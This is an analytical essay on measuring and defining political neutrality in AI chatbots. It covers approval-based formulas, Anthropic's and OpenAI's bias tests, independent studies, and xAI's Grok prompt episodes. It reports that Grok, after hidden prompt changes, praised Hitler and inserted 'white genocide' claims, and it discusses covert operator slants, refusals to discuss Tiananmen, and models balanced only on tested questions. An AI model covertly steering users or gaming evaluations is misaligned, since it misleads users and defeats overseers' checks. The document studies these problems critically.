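Stray proposes surveying people on each side of a disagreement and asking whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The neutral answer is the one that gets as much approval as possible while getting it equally from each side, a standard he calls maximum equal approval.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formula. Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the approval that the two sides give to answer $y$ for request $x$. Some answers are plainly worse than others, because an alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers left after removing these form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$. The winner is the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

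$$
y^\star_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \bigl| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \bigr|
$$

The following approval rates are invented. They are for three answers to the question "Should the country admit more immigrants?"

| Answer | People who want more immigration | People who want less | People who want temporary workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for more immigration | 85% | 25% | 35% |
| B: gives the cases for more and for less | 68% | 64% | 30% |
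| C: declines to discuss it | 40% | 40% | 40% |

For the first two groups alone, C has no gap, but both groups prefer B to C, so C is not on the frontier. A and B are on the frontier, with gaps of 60 and 4 points, and B wins because its gap is smaller. Finding the frontier before comparing gaps prevents a model from winning by serving every group equally badly.

The third group would admit workers for a few years but let nobody settle. They dislike B because it presents a choice between two policies they reject. Including them puts C back on the frontier, since they approve of it more than any other answer. If the gap now means the largest difference in approval between any two groups, it is 60 points for A, 38 for B and 0 for C. C, the refusal, therefore wins, although the answers and the first two groups' views have not changed. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum approval would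 also select B with two groups and C with three.

A developer could respond by writing a fourth answer that also covers temporary work. If 62%, 60% and 58% of the three groups approved of it, it would beat C with every group and win, with a gap of 4 points between its highest and lowest approval. So counting another side can improve the answer, though approval from the other two falls slightly. But whether B is neutral or biased depends on whether the third group counts as a side.

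The real results are encouraging for questions with two clear sides. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers about 20 disputed policies, with ratings converted to a 0 to 1 scale. Answers with one short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side, and came out best on 60% of the issues. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 among people who shared their view and less than 0.5 among the others, so partisans lost fairly little when answers were balanced. The default answers of xAI's Grok, like C in the invented example, were balanced but rarely the best available. They scored 0.60 and 0.61 with the two groups and reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues.

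People can approve of an answer that is false, and those with strong opinions tend to think that even balanced coverage is against them. Stray and colleagues hope that each side will catch the other's misleading arguments, but they tested the method only on policy questions that involve values, such as carbon taxes, and not on factual questions such as whether the climate is changing.

### Who decides what counts as a side

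An answer can't include every opinion, so somebody has to decide which ones to leave out. This decision matters a great deal under maximum equal approval, because the method compares approval percentages within groups, so a group with 5% of the population counts as much as one with 60%. Stray and colleagues consider this equal weighting an advantage, since small groups often have less power.

One way to choose the sides is to count people. Stray's research proposal *Politically Neutral AI* (2025) would include views that "a significant number of people" actually hold. Stray and colleagues suggest a more exact method, in which a computer sorts a population of $n$ people into $k$ sides so that any sufficiently like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people is guaranteed representation. Suppose 15% of the people in the invented example want temporary workers only. A group needs 25% of the population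 to be guaranteed a place if there are four sides, but only 10% if there are ten. Whoever sets $k$ could therefore decide whether the balanced answer or the refusal wins.

Counting people also makes neutrality depend on where and when the survey is taken. Fisher and colleagues use "Should we have slavery?" as an example of a question with little or no debate, which a model can answer directly. A survey of American voters in the 1850s would have found large groups on both sides. A survey in a country with strict censorship might find only one side to a question because the government has silenced the other.

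Patten bases neutrality on people's fair opportunity to live by their own values, so a view that would deny others this opportunity has no claim to neutral treatment. That excludes support for slavery in any century, however popular it was. But anyone who applies this rule has to defend a particular value, and in some disputes each side will say the other should be excluded. Supporters of abortion rights say a ban takes away women's control of their own lives, and opponents say abortion takes away a child's whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for theories that require neutrality only towards reasonable people, since someone must decide how reasonable a person has to be to qualify.

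Measuring neutrality precisely still requires someone to judge which viewpoints count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two measures for an answer that gives several viewpoints. Coverage is the share of viewpoints on a reference list that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that are on the list. If the list has four viewpoints and the answer gives five, three of them from the list, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. If the people who keep the list then decide that the missing viewpoint is indefensible and delete it, coverage rises to 100% even though the answer hasn't changed. The paper treats the list as a product of the people who proposed and judged the viewpoints.

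Someone has to decide whether a question has more than one side before choosing which sides to present. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to directly answer questions about the rights in the UN's human rights declaration. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8.3% of the time because it usually presented several viewpoints instead. Whether Claude was being more neutral or treating a settled matter as a debate depends on whether those rights are open to political dispute. Users also disagree about which questions have more than one side. A participant in the study by Stray and colleagues objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers (public money that parents can spend on private schooling) because "There are not two sides of this coin".

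### Whether a matter of degree is enough

Models depart from neutrality by different amounts, which maximum equal approval can measure. The sceptic ignores these differences when concluding that every model steers because none is fully neutral. In the invented example with two groups, the gap is 4 points for B and 60 for A, so A treats the groups far more unequally.

It is less clear that Raz can support this reply. Fisher and colleagues quote him as saying that people can depart from neutrality to a greater or lesser extent, while Iwasa reads him as saying that the state can't even approximate it. Both readings make sense if neutrality depends on a baseline. People who agree on a baseline can say how far someone has departed from it, but without an agreed baseline they can't say whether Uruguay was neutral, let alone how neutral.

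The baseline problem is easier with a language model because a judge can ask the same model for the case for more immigration and the case for less, then compare the two answers. Each answer serves as the baseline for the other, so the judge doesn't need to know what an untouched model would have produced. The judge can therefore test for equal treatment even if, as the sceptic assumes, there is no neutral starting point. The comparison doesn't help in judging neutrality of effect, and it works only if people agree that the two requests are counterparts.

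The test should measure how unequally a model treats the two sides after a change, not which side the change helped. In the American study, GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.60 on the conservative side and 0.72 on the liberal side. If OpenAI retrained the model to give answers like the balanced ones, conservatives would like them more and liberals slightly less. The change would help conservatives, but the model would also treat the two sides more equally. Under the neutrality test, this isn't steering, but knowingly keeping the 12-point gap would need some defence.

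No theory defines how large a gap must be before it counts as steering. People can agree on clear cases without a threshold, but a developer and its critics could argue indefinitely about a gap of 5 or 10 points.

### The four test cases

A model that refuses to give anyone bomb-making instructions, whatever their politics and whoever the target is, passes a test of equal treatment. The refusal doesn't have equal effects, because it hinders violent movements more than nonviolent ones. That is a good reason to test for equal treatment rather than equal effects.

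The result for the climate case depends on whether the judge first classifies the cause of global warming as a political question or a question of fact. If it is political, a model that corrects only people who deny human-caused warming is treating the two sides unequally. If it is factual, the model should correct false claims from either side, including a claim that warming will wipe out humanity within ten years. A developer who corrected only the deniers' mistakes would then fail the test, even if every correction was accurate. But the judge can't use neutrality to decide which kind of question it is. Fisher and colleagues use the cause of global warming as an example of a question that their procedure for choosing an approximation handles badly.

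The refusal to discuss the Tiananmen killings fits the formal definition of refusal exactly, and it is the same for every user. Uniform neutrality and the test that swaps country names both catch it only if the model will discuss killings by other governments. If the model refuses to discuss any such killings, its silence still favours the governments, much as the father's silence favours the older child. People surveyed would probably approve of a factual account more than a refusal, but only if the survey included people who were free to learn what happened and to say what they thought.

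The immigration case fails the neutrality test most clearly. The user asked a neutral question on which the parties plainly disagree, and the model gave only one party's case. Supporters of both parties can see this without agreeing on immigration, and they can check it by asking the model to argue for the other party's policy. The developer might reply that rival models argue the other way, but that wouldn't make this model neutral. A company could also defend a partisan model by telling users that it is partisan, which would make the slant easier to see but wouldn't make the model treat the parties more equally.

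## Measuring even-handedness in practice

In a few minutes, a judge can compare a model's case for more immigration with its case for less, but judging the whole model takes hundreds of such comparisons, all made by the same standard. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a method for doing this in autumn 2025, and journalists and academics tried other methods in 2026. Their results differ, sometimes for the same company's models.

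### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic trains its Claude models to be even-handed, which means answering political requests from opposing sides with equal depth, engagement and quality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are on the same topic but come from opposite sides. For example, one might be about Democratic healthcare policy and the other about Republican healthcare policy. The requests cover nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, questions about evidence and funny stories.

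Another model, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades both answers on three criteria: whether both users got equally detailed and well-supported help (even-handedness), whether each answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and whether the tested model refused either request.

The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. With 1,350 pairs, 97% means about 40 uneven pairs and 66% means about 460. The top four are too close to rank. The comparison with GPT-5 is also not quite fair, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their usual system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. System prompts can noticeably change the scores.

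Even-handed models often left out the other side's arguments. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of its answers, and Grok 4 did so in 34%. Leaving them out isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the opposing case in it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors', so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. Models therefore seem to grade more consistently than people, but graders who agree can make the same mistake, and some agreement is due to chance. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

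GPT-5 and Claude differed most in their verdicts on Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer consisted only of a remark that the issue was complex and people disagree about it. Claude failed such pairs because the user had asked for more. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a vague answer counts as fair treatment.

The overall score also doesn't show which side a model favours. Suppose two models each fail 68 pairs, but the first gives conservatives the worse answer in all 68, while the second gives each side the worse answer 34 times. Both score 95%, but someone looking for political steering would be much more worried about the first. Anthropic has released its requests and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test and count the failures on each side.

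### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades answers one at a time. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The angry conservative question begins, "Our country is being invaded".

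GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- user invalidation, which is dismissing the user's view in political terms rather than correcting a fact;
- user escalation, which is repeating and amplifying the user's slant;
- personal political expression, which is stating a political opinion as the model's own;
- asymmetric coverage, which is stressing one side when there are several legitimate views and the user hasn't asked for just one;
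- political refusal, which is declining a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than its earlier models. The earlier scores were already low, with a worst result of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so the improvement is a few hundredths of a point. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Angry liberal questions drew more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

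OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed any sign of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code, so the share of political answers that are biased could be much higher. It could be up to 1% if one answer in 100 were about politics, and up to 10% if one in 1,000 were. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

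### One pair under both rubrics

Suppose one user asks a model for a short persuasive case for admitting more immigrants, and another asks for a similar case for admitting fewer. The first user gets three paragraphs, each with a reason and a statistic. The second gets three brief bullet points without evidence, followed by a note that many people dispute them. Both answers attribute the arguments to campaigners, and neither is rude.

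| Test | Criterion | Case for more | Case for fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Even-handedness | The pair fails | The pair fails |
| Anthropic | Opposing perspectives | Absent | Present |
| Anthropic | Refusal | No | No |
| OpenAI | User invalidation | No | No |
| OpenAI | User escalation | No | No |
| OpenAI | Personal political expression | No | No |
| OpenAI | Asymmetric coverage | No, the user asked for one side | No, the user asked for one side |
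| OpenAI | Political refusal | No | No |

The pair clearly fails Anthropic's main criterion, but each answer could score close to 0 under OpenAI's published definitions. OpenAI's grader scores one answer at a time, and each user received the one-sided case they had asked for, so someone would have to compare the two answers to find the unfairness.

A model could also do well with Anthropic's grader and badly with OpenAI's. Suppose two angry users complain about immigration policy from opposite sides, and the model tells each that they are right and their opponents are a disgrace. If the replies are equally long and well argued, Anthropic's grader could pass them as even-handed, but OpenAI's should mark both down for escalation and personal political expression.

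In the immigration test case, a model argues for one party's policy in reply to a neutral question. Such a model could still argue both sides well on request, and so do well on many of Anthropic's pairs. OpenAI's evaluation is closer to the test case. Its neutral questions should reveal this behavior, because a one-sided answer would count as asymmetric coverage.

### A newspaper's test and a Swedish study

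In mid-2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models, limited each answer to 30 words, and classified the arguments as left- or right-leaning, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and only right-leaning ones once. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both kinds in more than 90% of its answers. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes the same contrast between ChatGPT and Gemini.

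The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for other models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a model from the right-wing social media platform Gab, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, although Gab says it built the model on "Christian values and conservative principles".

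*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, tested models in a way closer to everyday use. The researchers asked six models for essays, speeches, policy briefs and social media posts about Swedish politics shortly before the September election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), for 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in total. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal.

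They compared each model's average position on 97 of the proposals with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, using

$$
D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} |b_i - p_i|
$$

where $b_i$ is the model's average score on proposal $i$, from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), and $p_i$ is the party's position, which can be −2, −1, +1 or +2. A smaller $D$ means closer agreement. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says it isn't possible to say that the models support any party.

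Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced texts would have $b_i = 0$ for every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average size of that party's positions. A party with strong positions on every proposal would be 2 away, and one with strong positions on only half of them would be 1.5 away. The balanced model would look closest to whichever party had the fewest strong positions, whatever those positions were. This probably affects the result for OpenAI's model, which wrote mostly balanced texts and whose distances from the eight parties ranged only from 1.52 to 1.78.

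The results for single proposals are more informative. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.459 and the other five models averaged +0.827. On repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, Grok scored +1.922 and the others averaged +0.789. The other models leaned in favour of both the progressive proposal and the conservative one, so they seem to have been agreeing with whatever wording they were given. Grok took the conservative side both times. It also differed from the others on migration and crime.

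### Why the verdicts conflict

The following results all concern four companies, although the tests used different versions of their models.

| Company | Anthropic: even-handed pairs | *Washington Post*: 30-word answers | Bruinsma and colleagues: usual response to 107 neutral requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% left only | Balanced on 77, only in favour on 2 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% left only | Balanced on 31, only in favour on 21 |
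| Google | 97% | Over 90% both sides | Balanced on 43, only in favour on 27 |
| xAI | 96% | Left only more often than right only | Balanced on 9, only in favour on 50 |

(On the remaining Swedish proposals, most models had no usual response. "In favour" means in favour of the proposal, which might be left- or right-wing.)

OpenAI's models look the most one-sided in the *Washington Post* test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. One likely reason is the length of the answers. The *Post* set a 30-word limit, while Bruinsma and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, in the Swedish test. A model that would have written four balanced paragraphs may use up a short answer on the argument it ranks highest. A balanced answer can still fit within 30 words. "Supporters say immigration fills jobs and enriches communities; opponents say it strains housing and public services.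 Evidence on wages is mixed" takes 21, and Gemini usually wrote something similar.

A forced choice between yes and no can reveal habits that have little to do with politics. Barmettler (2026), in *Invisible Coalition Partner*, reports that Grok and Mistral voted no on 83–94% of Swiss referendum proposals, regardless of their political direction. In the Swedish writing tasks, both models frequently wrote only in favour of the proposal. Someone who saw only one of these results might mistake a general tendency to say yes or no for a political opinion.

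The wording of a request can also affect the results. Bruinsma and colleagues give an example of a neutral request that asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an essay in favour. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals in response to neutral requests. Anthropic avoids this problem by asking for both sides, but its test measures how well a model argues when asked, whereas the *Washington Post* measured which arguments a model gives without being asked for a particular side. A Claude model could therefore be even-handed in 94% of pairs and still give only left-leaning arguments in 43% of short answers.

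The choice of topics alone can change a test's verdict. Overall, Grok was equally close to a centre-left party and a centre-right one, but a test limited to migration, crime and gender would have placed it clearly to the right of the other models. DeepSeek's position on Swedish proposals was similar to those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral, but those proposals didn't test how it handles questions about the Tiananmen killings. Anthropic and OpenAI both built their tests mainly around American politics, so a model could refuse every question about the killings without lowering its score.

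The same text can also count as left-wing in one country and moderate in another. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, all the models leaned towards the Democrats in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), a similar American study from which they took their writing tasks. They suggest that their Swedish results differ because Sweden is generally further left, with higher taxes and more generous welfare. Miyazaki and Hall, who ran an experiment during Japan's 2026 election, point out that the vast majority of studies of political bias concern American models and American politics.

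Studies in neighbouring countries can still reach opposite headline conclusions. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that a Danish team tested several leading models in February and March 2026, judged them biased, and advised against using them for political advice. Language may contribute to such differences. In Barmettler's study, Mistral approved 17% of the referendum proposals when he asked in German and 82% when he asked in Romansh, a Swiss minority language. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across languages 98% of the time.

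Finally, the results depend on how the grader classifies each answer. A grader that sorts arguments into left and right has to decide, for instance, whether building nuclear power stations to cut emissions is a left-wing argument about the climate or a right-wing one about energy. The Swedish researchers used a single Google model as the grader, and had prepared 540 texts for people to check, but that check was unfinished. Their finding that Grok differs from the other models is fairly safe because the same grader read all the texts, but the exact scores are less certain.

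The immigration case needs a test with a neutral question, room for a full answer and a grader with no stake in the result, and none of these tests quite meets all three requirements. OpenAI asks suitable questions but grades its own models. The *Washington Post* is independent but limited answers to 30 words, and the neutral requests in the Swedish study tend to invite support.

### Training a model to be even-handed

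Developers train even-handedness with the same methods they use for other behavior. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit a list of written character traits. One trait is answering in such a way that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative ...". Others are avoiding taking sides on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and respecting traditional values alongside more progressive views. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app contains similar instructions.

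Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives some idea of what training can achieve without those instructions. With no system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1%. Most of the improvement was on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. Anthropic revises the test occasionally, so these scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025.

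OpenAI's progress is harder to follow. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that month, reports safety results on disallowed content, mental health, jailbreaks and factual errors, but none on political bias. An outsider who wanted to know whether these models are more balanced than GPT-5 would have to test them.

The sceptic can argue from this evidence that if neutrality has to be trained in, it looks like one more position that a developer has chosen to favour. At the least, the fact that a developer trained its model on political subjects doesn't prove that it steered the model toward a viewpoint.

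There is still a difference in what the developer asks for. Swapping the words "conservative" and "liberal" in Anthropic's trait leaves the requested behaviour unchanged, but swapping the parties' names in an instruction to argue for one party's immigration policy reverses it. Supporters of either party can run this check if the developer publishes its instructions or lets someone read them.

The check is less useful for deciding where an instruction applies. Anthropic limits one of its traits to complex issues on which Claude believes "reasonable people can disagree", and swapping party names doesn't show whether climate change should count as one of them. A developer could also write symmetrical instructions and then exempt the subjects on which it wanted a particular answer.

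Training may also make the scores less informative. OpenAI built its evaluation to train its models as well as test them, and a model rewarded for balance on one kind of question may learn to be balanced mainly on similar questions. Both companies' published tests are also narrower than real use. Anthropic's covers only one short request at a time, and OpenAI's leaves out answers that rely on web searches. Tam's measurements of Llama 3.1 suggest that partisan structure can remain inside a model whose answers look balanced. A judge would learn more from questions the developer had never seen, including some asked late in a long conversation.

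## Motive, disclosure and user control as the dividing line

Comparing a model's answers can reveal a slant, but not who wanted it or whether users know about it. Someone judging a change could use those facts instead, calling it ordinary alignment if the developer made it for the users' benefit, told them about it or let them reverse it, and political steering if the developer made it secretly for its own purposes.

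### What Ball and Hackemann count as misuse

Ball and Hackemann build several of these ideas into their definition of misuse. They call a use of alignment methods misuse, even in the strictest sense of the word, if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and the access to information set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948.
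2. It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users, who can neither see the decisions nor do anything about them.

The first condition is useful in practice because almost every state has formally committed itself to the Declaration, so a critic can hold a censoring government to a standard it has accepted. Read literally, though, the condition covers too much. Article 19 of the Declaration protects the freedom to seek and receive information, with no exception for bomb-making instructions. Article 29 allows laws to limit rights to protect other people's rights, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. A judge could use it to defend the bomb-making refusal, but would first have to apply the harm test and decide that the refusal protects people.

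The first condition also leaves out slants that violate nobody's rights. Someone who gets only one party's view on immigration can still hold any opinion and read other sources. And a company that won't discuss a subject isn't obviously violating its customers' rights, any more than a newspaper that ignores a story.

The second condition covers some of these cases, but not a sincere and openly declared ideology. Suppose the owner of a popular chatbot has it argue for less immigration, believes this would benefit everyone, gains nothing from it and announces the policy on the front page. This is hard to call a private interest, and users can see what the owner is doing, but the chatbot might still change millions of minds. Or suppose a developer secretly fits its model to the politics of 60% of its users. That serves a large group rather than a few powerful people, but the other 40% have just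 as much reason to complain.

Parts of the second condition also apply to ordinary safety work. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec, and keeps some detailed policies confidential because they could reveal dangerous information. Its models' refusal to explain bomb-making therefore serves a powerful company, partly under rules that users can't read. The refusal doesn't count as misuse only because it isn't "at the expense of users", and applying that phrase requires judging whether the change does harm.

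Ball and Hackemann offer the two conditions as a minimum, so a bad case that meets neither is not a counterexample. But the conditions cover only the clearest abuses, and a reader who wants to sort every change to a model will need more.

### OpenAI's rules on agendas and objectivity

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. Under one of its rules, the model must never steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". OpenAI says steering can include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics.

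The words "of its own" are important because an operator's agenda is a separate matter. Operators and users can override the default of objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. Context is enough to override less important defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. In its 2026 account of the document, OpenAI explains that a model's factual stance shouldn't shift because of such hints, and that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change "transparent and legible".

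A user who asks a model for a conservative view knows where the slant came from. If an operator asks for it in a system prompt, the user may know nothing about it, and the operator can also tell the model to keep the prompt confidential. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, so an operator who hides a slant may be breaking them, but the model will normally follow the operator's instructions.

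Refusing to discuss Tiananmen violates the rule that no topic is off limits, but that rule has the lowest level of authority, so context alone can override it. This is sensible for a recipe app, whose operator has no reason to want it to discuss massacres. But it also lets an operator with worse motives easily keep a subject out of the conversation.

OpenAI sets stricter rules for its own products, such as ChatGPT. It promises not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in these products, and says that third-party customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. It also commits to being open about significant changes to the model's behaviour, including those it makes because of local laws.

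These commitments have gaps. The promise about objectivity covers only intentional slants in system messages, but a company can also slant a model through training. The rule that local versions can't override the main principles has an exception for legal compliance, so a government could require something OpenAI would not have chosen. OpenAI encourages operators to follow its stricter rules but doesn't require them to.

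Still, outsiders can hold a company to a published standard. OpenAI argues that publishing one helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Without one, a company can call any embarrassing slant an accident, and outsiders have no document to check that claim against.

### Requested, announced and hidden slants

The same one-sided paragraph about immigration can reach a reader in three ways:

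| Slant | Who chooses it | Does the user know? | How can the user avoid it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The user | Yes | Ask for something else | A student wants one side of a debate |
| Announced | The operator or developer | Yes, if the notice is easy to find | Use another product | A party runs a chatbot under its own name |
| Hidden | The operator or developer | No | Find out first, then leave | A general-purpose chatbot has secret instructions to favour a party |

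A slant that the user asks for is of little concern, because the user still controls the conversation. The Model Spec tells the model to write one-sided arguments on request, such as a case for limiting buildings to three storeys or for Stalin as a good leader.

A single line on the screen may be enough to disclose a political slant. In OpenAI's example about affirmative action, the model answers as an opponent of the policy because the operator told it to. If the page is headed "Debate an opponent of affirmative action", the user knows what to expect, but without the heading the same answer looks like the considered view of a general assistant.

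### The Grok episodes

Elon Musk owns both the social network X and Grok's developer, xAI. X users can ask Grok questions in public posts. In 2025 xAI repeatedly had to explain why Grok's answers had changed, and its explanations left an unusually full record of one company's motives and disclosures.

In the first episode, in February, Grok briefly told users that it had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that Babuschkin said the employee "thought it would help", that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

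On 14 May 2025 somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. Asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, it called the genocide claim "highly debated", then cited both campaigners' evidence of attacks on white farmers and South African courts' rejection of the claim. The reply was slanted because it raised the subject at all and presented an unfounded claim as an open debate, though a grader checking for both sides might have passed it.

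xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes, said that an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. Whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for problems around the clock. But it did not disclose who was responsible or how they had changed the model, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out.

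The motive is still in dispute. Ball and Hackemann cite the episode as an example of a model deliberately realigned to promote Musk's agenda, and Musk was making similar claims about South Africa at the time. xAI says an employee broke the rules. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, so they can't yet use a test that depends on motive to classify the episode.

In June 2025, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk publicly accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Around the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Another new instruction was to assume that subjective views in the media were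 biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation.

Late on 7 July, a further update went live. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on 8 July and suspended Grok's replies that evening. A few days later, xAI explained that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One instruction told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists.

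Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the line about not being afraid to offend had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. Two months after promising openness, the company had used instructions that the public couldn't read. Willison also relays an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, that changing the prompt doesn't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If Bicking is right, part of the cause was in Grok's training or safeguards, and publishing every prompt would not have fully explained Grok's behavior.

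*The New York Times* measured the political effect of xAI's prompts by asking Grok 41 survey questions under versions used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it said the left. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts produced much of the slant.

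The best evidence of motive comes from Musk's posts. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then became "low fertility rates", one of Musk's known concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

If motive is the only test, the fertility answer is steering and the praise of Hitler is an accident, even though the praise was far worse. That may be the right way to classify them, but it would be a poor guide to which problem to fix first. A developer who loosens a model's restraints for political reasons also bears some responsibility for results nobody wanted.

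Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that by March 2026, Musk and xAI were openly advertising a new version, Grok 4.20, as the only "non-woke" chatbot. That October, the research studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University published a test of Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They asked both models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

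OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface, with a prompt that required a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to give one. (Parikh later got the consumer apps to answer with simple changes of wording, and their choices largely matched.) The reply explains why the model chose a candidate, but not why it nearly always chose a Democrat. Someone who asks for a recommendation hasn't requested that slant.

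Web searches seem to explain part of Grok's result. Grok relied partly on conservative sources, and without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found additional hidden instructions in some of the Grok requests. These instructions need not be political, but they make it harder to tell where the recommendations came from.

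### Loyalty to an owner

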